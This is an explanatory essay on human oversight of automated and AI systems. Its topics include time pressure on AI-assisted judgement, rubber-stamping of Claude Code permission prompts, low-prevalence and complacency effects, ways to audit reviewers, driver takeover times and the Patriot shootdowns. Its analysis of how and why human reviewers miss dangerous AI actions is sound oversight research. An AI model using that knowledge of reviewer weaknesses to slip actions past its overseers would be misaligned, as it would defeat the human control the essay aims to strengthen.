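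In a second experiment, with 479 people, extra time looked less useful because it did little to offset the harm from wrong AI advice. One group had 25 seconds for questions on which the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest, while another had 17.5 seconds for every question. When the AI had low confidence and was wrong, the first group was right 37.5% of the time and the second 36.4%. People who answered the same questions without AI, also in 25 seconds, were right 62% of the time.

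Another group had the same 25 and 10 seconds, and was also told whether the AI's confidence was high or low. This group correctly answered 43.8% of the questions that the AI got wrong with low confidence. Knowing why a case deserves attention may therefore matter more than having extra seconds for it. But no group saw the AI's confidence without the uneven time limits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the confidence information from that of the time limits. Across all the questions, every group scored between 61% and 62%, including the people who worked alone.

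In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer a spatial reasoning or counting problem by themselves, then see the AI's suggestion and give a final answer. The researchers limited the time for each stage separately. People with more time after the suggestion were more likely to follow it, while the effect of time before it depended on the task. People tended to keep their first answer.

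More time after the advice thus made people follow the AI less in Rastogi and colleagues' study, where participants started with the AI's answer, and more in Cao and colleagues' study, where they started with their own. Both results make sense if people need time to move away from the answer they started with. A short final stage would then make them more likely to keep that answer. The two studies used different tasks, however, so this is a hypothesis that still needs testing. Swaroop and colleagues also put people under time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), but did not vary the time before and after the advice separately.

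*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency medical services, summarises earlier research as showing that people with enough time after receiving advice evaluate it better and follow it less blindly. They could still follow the AI more often overall, provided that they use the time to accept good suggestions and reject bad ones.

A limit on the whole task squeezes both stages. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 paid online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. Everyone worked under three sets of rules:

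- In the baseline, each correct answer earned a bonus of $0.50.
- In the penalty condition, each wrong answer also cost $0.80.
- In the timed condition, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

People had averaged about 30 seconds per review without the limit, so most could have worked at nearly their usual pace. Instead they rushed and averaged 20 seconds. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

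In a study by Haduong and Smith, a time limit seems to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad, at least among those who saw explanations written by ChatGPT. In that group, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice significantly less often under the time limit, and people whose first answer was right kept it significantly less often when the AI was wrong. Haduong and Smith suggest that people under the time limit relied more on the AI, and one participant reported that on timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But if people had only become more compliant, they would have switched to correct advice more often.

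The task limits how far this result applies to experts. Without help, people judge these reviews correctly about 55% of the time, so Haduong and Smith's participants had little knowledge of their own for checking the AI's advice. A pathologist or an air battle manager usually knows much more about the cases they judge.

### Pressure from stakes

People can also feel pressure because a mistake would have serious consequences, even when nobody limits their time. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, a penalty for mistakes made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. But their accuracy barely changed, and in two of the three groups they became somewhat more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI disagreed.

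Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found something similar with 52 paid online participants, who looked at images of imaginary creatures and decided whether each had an invented bone disease. Each person judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI that was right about 28 of them. Roughly half the participants heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The others heard that it was life-threatening and that they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

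The people with more at stake took longer when the AI advised them, but they were no more accurate, and they accepted more of its wrong diagnoses. Johnson suggests that the images left people unsure of their own judgement, and that pressure then led them to defer to the AI.

Johnson also compared quick and slow decisions in cases where the person had been right at first and the AI was wrong. When stakes were low and people were under less pressure, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time was associated with roughly triple the odds of keeping the correct answer. With high stakes, the same increase made almost no difference. Johnson didn't control how long people took, and they may have spent longer on the cases they found hardest.

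These results fit the evidence-accumulation model if higher stakes raise the threshold without raising the rate at which people gather useful evidence. When that rate is close to zero, as it may be for amateurs judging hotel reviews, people can think much longer and learn very little. Similarly, if a manager tells reviewers that they are personally responsible for every approval, they may take longer without catching more errors. Neither study tested professionals, who may know how to use the extra time.

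### A fast AI and a slow one

The machine's speed can affect how much a person thinks before its advice arrives. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared a fast AI with a slower, more accurate one. Seventeen laboratory participants wore virtual-reality headsets and watched the view from a simulated drone. As each object came into sight, they had about 2.5 seconds to decide whether it was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's advice, and the researchers warned participants that it could be wrong.

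When the AI was right, people were correct 87% of the time with the fast AI and 90% with the slow one. When its advice was misleading, their accuracy fell to 50.2% with the fast AI, about chance, and 61.1% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues think the delay let people form their own impression first, which in the model's terms means they had gathered some evidence before the AI's advice shifted them toward one answer.

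The experiment cannot show that speed caused the difference, because the two AIs also differed in accuracy. If participants had noticed that the fast AI made more mistakes, they should have trusted it less and resisted its errors better. They did the opposite, which gives some reason to suspect speed. To find out, researchers would have to vary the delay while keeping accuracy the same.

Baker and colleagues also simulated teams by combining the recorded answers of people who had worked alone. When the AI misled everyone, simulated teams of eight were right 74% of the time with the fast AI and 100% of the time with the slow one. The researchers attribute the gap to the fast AI tending to push people into the same mistake at the same moment, because combining answers helps only if people make different mistakes.

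The 100% figure needs particular caution. If eight people each have a 61% chance of being right and judge independently, a simple majority vote, with ties settled by a coin toss, will be right only about 73% of the time. The simulation weighted people's answers by how quickly they responded, so much of the team's apparent advantage may come from that weighting. An organisation that had eight reviewers work with a slow AI and counted their votes should not expect near-perfect accuracy.

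## Why do people approve almost everything a reliable machine proposes?

People also approve almost everything a machine proposes when they are under no time pressure. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and it waits until the programmer answers. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

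### The permission-prompt study

That figure alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts, so Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous one. A research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

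Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With a sample this large, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the figure describes programmers at work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command deleted a file, and people protecting their own projects may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also makes the product, and it published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Programmers working on their own code would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands even if they caught three times as many as the testers did.

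Each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so we can't tell from the study how consistent any individual was. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands. If they blocked one in ten of those too, little of the 13.6% would reflect real detection.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. About five in six testers approved the command even early in a session, so changes in people over a session explain only part of the failure.

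Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single prompts. A plan describes what the user will get, and it gives them more to disagree with than one command does. Some of those rejections probably come from users who changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors users catch. But it suggests that many users pay attention when the question seems worth answering.

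Four things could explain why people approve almost everything a reliable machine proposes: they get used to the prompts, errors are rare, they trust a machine with a good record, and their incentives make delay worse for them than a missed error.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. It depends on the prompt itself, regardless of what the person believes about the machine behind it. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two after three exposures. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) report that neural responses also weaken as warnings repeat. Some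 of the drop in attention may therefore occur before people consciously decide to ignore the message.

Much of that drop in reading time is harmless, because nobody needs 15 seconds to reread a familiar message. Permission prompts are more troublesome because they look the same each time but contain different commands. A programmer who has learned to click "approve" may do so without reading the new command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue".

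### Rare errors

People who look for something rare often miss it, even when they would easily recognise it if it were common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it most in medical imaging and baggage screening.

Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where cancer was much more common, appearing in half the cases, and they missed only 12%, as HealthManagement's *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports.

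The effect can be very large when targets are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a game in which players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Signal detection theory separates two possible explanations. People might become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or they might demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the evidence people demanded, but no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from harmless items. The effect was about as strong in professionals as in novices. Smaller studies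 tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

A calculation shows how far a sensible reviewer's threshold can move. Suppose each action gives off signs of danger that add up to a score. Safe actions average 0, dangerous ones average d, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, and let C be how many times worse it is to approve a dangerous action than to block a safe one. The reviewer who wants the lowest total cost should block an action when its score exceeds

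threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − p) / (pC)) / d

With d = 2, the formula gives these results:

| Dangerous actions | Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Dangerous actions the reviewer blocks | Safe actions the reviewer blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Equal | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 200 | Equal | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 20 times higher | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 200 | 199 times higher | 84% | 16% |

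The reviewer is equally good at telling dangerous actions from safe ones in every row. When danger is rare and blocking a safe action is considered as bad as allowing a dangerous one, the reviewer who makes the fewest mistakes allows 95% of the dangerous actions. To catch 84% of them, the reviewer has to block about one safe action in six, which programmers would not tolerate. Setting a threshold this way is reasonable only if the two mistakes are weighted correctly, and a deleted database is much more than 20 times worse than an unnecessary question.

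Feedback can strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments that gave people feedback after every search on whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect's size in jobs where people seldom learn whether they missed something.

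Reviewing a command also differs from searching an image because a dangerous command is already visible, and the reviewer only has to read and understand it. The rarity of dangerous commands may still affect how much evidence of danger people demand, but the percentages from baggage screening and mammograms may not carry over to software.

### Trust in a good record

People learn from a machine's record as well as from the prompts it produces. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such learning can weaken monitoring. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched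 between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people then detected failures very efficiently however reliable the system was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, likewise concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This suggests that people shift their attention to where they think it is needed, and a programmer who gets a permission prompt in the middle of other work has many other things to attend to.

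Some of this trust is reasonable. A person who starts with no idea how often a machine makes dangerous proposals, and then sees n safe ones in a row, can estimate the chance that the next will be dangerous with a standard rule:

1 / (n + 2)

The estimated chance that the next proposal is unsafe is 14% after five safe proposals, about 2% after 50, and 0.2% after 500. It therefore makes sense to examine the 501st proposal less suspiciously than the sixth. But the reviewer can also read the proposal itself, and a command that would erase a company's backups is alarming whatever came before it. The estimate also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones, so 500 safe edits to a web page provide little reassurance about a change to a payment system.

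Early reliance on a system can also make its later errors harder to notice. In research described in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Spatola found that systems giving direct answers encouraged more reliance over time than systems that supported people's own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors.

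Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether an AI label alone makes experts defer. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was right.

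When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair one if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval about 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

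Teachers in both groups corrected the harsh grade, on average removing about half of its three-point error. The AI label reduced these corrections. Its effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the estimates overlap too much to establish that these groups differed from the rest.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent. That explanation is shaky because teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both versions. They also gave those ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been partly justifying their choice. The study is good evidence that teachers defer to a label, but each teacher judged only one exercise, with the answers already marked, so it is poor evidence of how they would handle a stack of ambiguous essays.

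Less effort doesn't always lead to more agreement. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), online participants judged whether statements were true or false after seeing an AI's estimate. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but overall they gave its predictions too little weight. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. For example, if an AI that is 95% sure is right 95% of the time, people who sometimes overrule it without good reason will score below 95%.

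The fact-checkers under-used the AI's advice mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but trusted their own impressions too much, and putting in less effort made those impressions only slightly less accurate. A person can therefore skim a case and still wrongly overrule the machine. Fact-checkers must choose an answer whether or not they agree with the AI, whereas someone facing a permission prompt can keep working by clicking "approve". This may help explain why people under-use advice in one setting and accept nearly every proposal in the other.

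### Who pays for delay

Delays are easier to see than missed errors. A careful check also takes the reviewer's time, while a bad proposal may harm someone else. Spatola argues that productivity targets and the burden of questioning a system can make it rational for reviewers to accept proposals, even when their organisation wants scrutiny.

Data on Claude Code suggests that people will change their settings to avoid the delay. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic doesn't say why people made these choices, but habituation can't fully explain them, because changing a setting is deliberate.

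Changing the incentives helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones, but rarity still affected their performance more than reward did. In Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, penalties made people slower but hardly more accurate.

### When inattention makes sense

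Suppose one action in 200 is dangerous and each review takes 30 seconds. Both figures are invented. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the number of reviews needed for one catch is

200 / 0.136 ≈ 1,470

That is about 12 hours of reviewing. If the catch rate falls to 5%, as it did late in the sessions, one catch takes 4,000 reviews, or about 33 hours.

More generally, a review is worth the time when

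p × q × L > t

Here p is the share of actions that are dangerous, q is the share of those that the reviewer catches, L is the loss that a catch prevents, and t is the time a review takes, with L and t in the same units. At a 13.6% catch rate, reviewing is worthwhile only if the average dangerous action would cause a loss of more than 12 hours of work. Ignoring prompts is therefore a sensible use of time when they concern scratch files that take five minutes to restore, but a serious mistake when a bad command could destroy a customer database.

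A hurried check may be a poor compromise between reading properly and not reading at all. Suppose a careful review takes two minutes and catches 80% of dangerous actions. One catch then takes 250 reviews, or a little over eight hours, which is less time than a catch takes with the 30-second method. Careful review is the better choice if the average loss is greater than that, and otherwise it would be better to skip the reviews altogether. With these numbers, the 30-second check is never the best option, but an organisation may get it by demanding approval of everything and allowing little time for it.

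The average loss hides big differences between actions. A programmer who skims requests to read files and studies requests to delete them could save most of the review time and still prevent most of the harm. But this works only if the programmer notices when a request is unusual. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to react to a clearly dangerous command, which suggests they had stopped distinguishing between prompts at all.

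Who bears the loss also matters. If the programmer would lose two hours to a bad command and the company would lose 200, the company has a very good reason to spend 12 hours preventing it, but the programmer has little personal reason to do so.

### How to recognise a rubber stamp

A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading the proposals. If one proposal in 200 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the bad ones and blocks nothing else approves 99.93%, and someone who reads nothing approves 100%. These rates differ by at most half a percentage point, so a few rejections over matters of taste would hide the difference. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, up from 93% in an earlier account. The agent may have improved, its users may have become less careful, or both.

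Planting errors gives a more direct answer, because the organisation knows which proposals are wrong. Many countries require this in airport security. Threat Image Projection software adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

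Planting errors to test reviewers can also change how well they perform, because it makes errors more common. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search displays of misshapen Ls for a T, which appeared in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 extra displays, with feedback after each, improved detection in the ordinary ones. A reviewer's score on proposals with many planted errors may therefore overstate how well that person performs without them.

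Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people look for both Ts and Os, detection improved more for whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Reviewers who see many planted typing errors might get better at finding typing errors but no better at finding a flawed security setting. Adding a second reviewer is an alternative to planting errors, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan.

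Planting only a few errors disturbs the work less but gives a less precise estimate of the catch rate. If a reviewer catches seven of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. That range is narrow enough to show that the oversight is weak, but too wide to rank reviewers. Waiting for real errors takes far longer, because at a rate of one in 200, about 10,000 proposals are needed to produce 50 errors. Some of the planted cases should also be harmless, as in the mammogram study, because otherwise a reviewer who blocked everything would get a perfect score.

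Reading times are easier to collect. A person who approves a 200-word proposal in one second cannot have read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that they did, since they may have been answering email. Checking whether reviewers slow down for long, unfamiliar or risky proposals is more informative. If they spend two seconds on every proposal, they are probably responding to the approval box without reading the text.

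Reversal rates, which show how often reviewers overturn the machine, are useful only when they are measured separately for its right and wrong proposals. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment rejected the AI's planted errors far more often than its other answers, so they were exercising judgement. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong proposals equally often slows the work without protecting against errors.

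Organisations can also have independent experts re-examine a random sample of approved proposals without telling the experts that anyone has approved them. Suppose an earlier audit found five dangerous proposals per 1,000 before review. If reviewers catch 80% of these, about one per 1,000 should remain among the approved proposals. If the experts still find about five, the reviewers are catching few or none, however long they spend on each proposal.

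## Can a person step in before a fast system does harm?

A person on the loop has to catch the machine's mistake and stop it in time. That is possible only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time before harm

The time a person has to step in starts at the first sign of trouble they could see or hear. It ends at the last moment when stepping in would still prevent the harm, which can come well before the harm itself. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) sounds an alarm because a lorry has stopped 240 metres ahead. The car would hit the lorry in eight seconds, but hard braking takes about 64 metres, so the driver has to brake within 5.9 seconds. A driver who needs one second to notice the alarm, three to understand the situation, and half a second each to decide and brake has 0.9 seconds to spare. Increasing the speed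 by a third, to 40 metres per second, lengthens the braking distance to 114 metres and cuts the available time nearly in half, to 3.1 seconds, so the same driver would brake almost two seconds too late.

An alarm helps people notice a problem sooner. Without one, they have to spot it themselves, and the National Academies report that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous or away from the centre of their vision. A 30-second veto window, like the one in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, is useless if nobody notices the announcement in that time.

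A person takes longer to understand the situation when they have not been following events or cannot see how the machine works. They take longer to decide when a mistaken intervention would also do harm, or when they need someone else's permission. The time to act includes finding the right control and waiting for the command to take effect.

Faster machines also leave people less time to step in before harm occurs. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that AI agents that delegate tasks to each other shorten the time between a failure and its consequences. In one of their scenarios, a system keeps reassigning tasks as the status of military units changes, and the officers monitoring it have the least time to step in when operations move fastest. Richard and colleagues also cite research on remote supervision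 in which available time was one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, often stronger than experience.

For very fast systems, the National Academies do not expect people on the loop to step in before an error occurs. Afterwards, people may only be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves. How much that helps depends on whether the harm builds up. If software sends one wrong payment a second and a person takes a minute to stop it, 60 wrong payments go out, but the person prevents all the later ones. If a different system launches a missile by mistake, switching it off a minute later may not save anyone.

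### The cost of only watching

People who are out of the loop respond to failures more slowly, because they notice them later and then have to work out what is happening. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness was low most likely because people were passively receiving information instead of actively working through it. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept over the task.

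According to the National Academies, people who share the task with the machine are more aware of what is happening than people who only watch it, but the difference is generally too small to solve the problem. In experiments, giving people the whole task back from time to time has reduced their workload and helped preserve their skills. Clearer displays help only once the person is looking at them.

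### Taking back the wheel

The most detailed measurements come from automated driving, where some cars drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after the request or after a hazard became visible.

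The averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it probably shows how long drivers chose to take more than how long they needed. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| What differed | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver was holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
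| Driver was doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Driver had their eyes closed | +1.19 seconds |
| Driver had more time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Driver had already taken over once | −1.00 second |
| Request used sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The large effect of holding a device suggests that much of the delay is physical, since drivers have to put the device down and move their arms. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld activities wherever a takeover could be urgent.

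Nearly all these studies used simulators, and their averages leave out drivers who never responded. Many participants also took over several times, so they were more prepared than someone who has to take over once a year. But the studies may also overestimate takeover times in some ways. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds. When nothing was urgent, drivers in a study by Eriksson and Stanton took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to EE World.

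This spread matters more for safety than the average does. Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a few are very slow. Suppose takeover times average three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve. A limit of three seconds would then be too short in 41% of takeovers, five seconds in 9%, and seven seconds in 2%, or 20,000 in every million.

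Researchers have often given distracted drivers seven seconds to take over from the car, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves drivers poorly aware of the traffic and may be too short for most of them in practice. The studies they reviewed recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, which is on average about six seconds longer than drivers took to respond. If the warning comes much earlier, a driver who sees no problem may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a safety buffer.

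*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes 0.56 and 0.47 seconds after asking the driver to take over. Only a driver who was already watching the road could have responded in time.

### Regaining understanding

A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know what the surrounding cars are doing. In one simulator study, drivers looked away from their other task after about half a second, touched the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about three seconds. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) cite those figures in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* and then measure how long drivers take to understand the traffic around them.

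In one study, 34 people watched animated motorway scenes lasting between one and 20 seconds. After each scene, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own. Placement improved with viewing time up to about seven to 12 seconds and then levelled off, while judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

Drivers don't always need that much detail. The other cars' speeds differed from the participant's by at most 2.5 metres per second, which is hard to see, and someone braking for a stopped lorry can ignore most of them. Changing lanes at short notice requires more detail, because the driver has to know whether a car is coming up from behind. Lu and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which drivers needed at least eight seconds' notice to match drivers who had been in control throughout at detecting a hidden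 pedestrian hazard. Other simulator studies suggest that steering and speed can take 20 to 40 seconds to settle fully.

A quick takeover may therefore be a bad one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher braking and swerving and to moderately more crashes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because drivers respond fastest in emergencies, when crashes are more likely anyway. But in the 51-study review, takeovers were slower when requests were urgent, so it is unclear how much of the link urgency explains. Either way, a carmaker that measures only how soon drivers touch the controls could count a panicked swerve as a successful takeover.

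### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which intercept aircraft and missiles from the ground, shot down two friendly aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator runs out of time, the battery therefore fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

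On 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado descended, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identity check, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.

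The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with less attention to recognising false alarms. They followed the rules for self-defence and launched. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but a real missile could have killed them in that time.

They also lacked information that could have settled the question. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. No one had loaded the codes for a simpler identity check that all coalition aircraft used. With so little information, another minute watching the same screen might have helped only by giving the Tornado time to change course.

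The other shootdown followed an attempt to give people more control. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and helped examine what went wrong, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher could fire at once, and one did. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

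The Tornado's loss shows people acting too readily on the machine's classification. In the F-18 case, the officer either didn't know or didn't remember which mode the batteries were in, and an order meant to keep options open removed the last safeguard. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A general who asked for help afterwards described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

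An Army briefing that summer recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding batteries that work on their own, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also called for more operator involvement, as MIT Technology Review reported. The Air Force went further and required its own permission for every shot. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to ask permission, so it effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

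The Army later added checks to the firing process and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. By Hawley's account, though, training was not much longer by 2017, crews still changed jobs before they became experts, and similar errors still occurred in tests. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### Letting the machine act last

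Another solution is to leave control with the person until they no longer have time to act. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026) compares the time left before a hazard with the time the driver needs to react, take the controls and steady the car. If the driver has too little time, the car gives a stronger warning and starts to brake or steer itself.

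The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014, works on the same principle. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. While the path clears the ground by a safety margin, the system does not intervene. When any further delay would use up that margin, it performs the maneuver and then returns control to the pilot.

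A simplified calculation shows how it can find the last moment. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive loses a height of roughly

v² × (1 − cos θ) / a

where v is its speed, θ is the angle of the dive and a is the acceleration that bends its path upwards. At 250 metres per second, in a 45-degree dive, with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, it needs about 460 metres. It is losing 177 metres of height every second, so if it is 1,000 metres above flat ground, the pull-up has to start within 3.1 seconds. If the aircraft is upside down and needs a second to roll upright, only 2.1 seconds remain. The real system also has to allow for rising terrain and for errors in its map.

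Acting late also helps prevent needless interventions. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, then pull up themselves, and would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Pilots who intend to pull up have almost always done so by the last moment, and any who haven't are probably disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The designers therefore ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions.

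In 2016, Auto GCAS recovered an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out during a hard turn. An alarm would not have helped the unconscious pilot. The National Academies warn, however, that the system may make pilots more complacent.

### When people and machines give opposite orders

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which calculates when evasive action is needed but normally leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots. It estimates the time to a possible collision by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Aircraft 20 kilometres apart and closing at 500 metres per second have 40 seconds. TCAS first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger remains, it tells them to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends.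 Pilots can respond within seconds because TCAS leaves them little to work out or decide.

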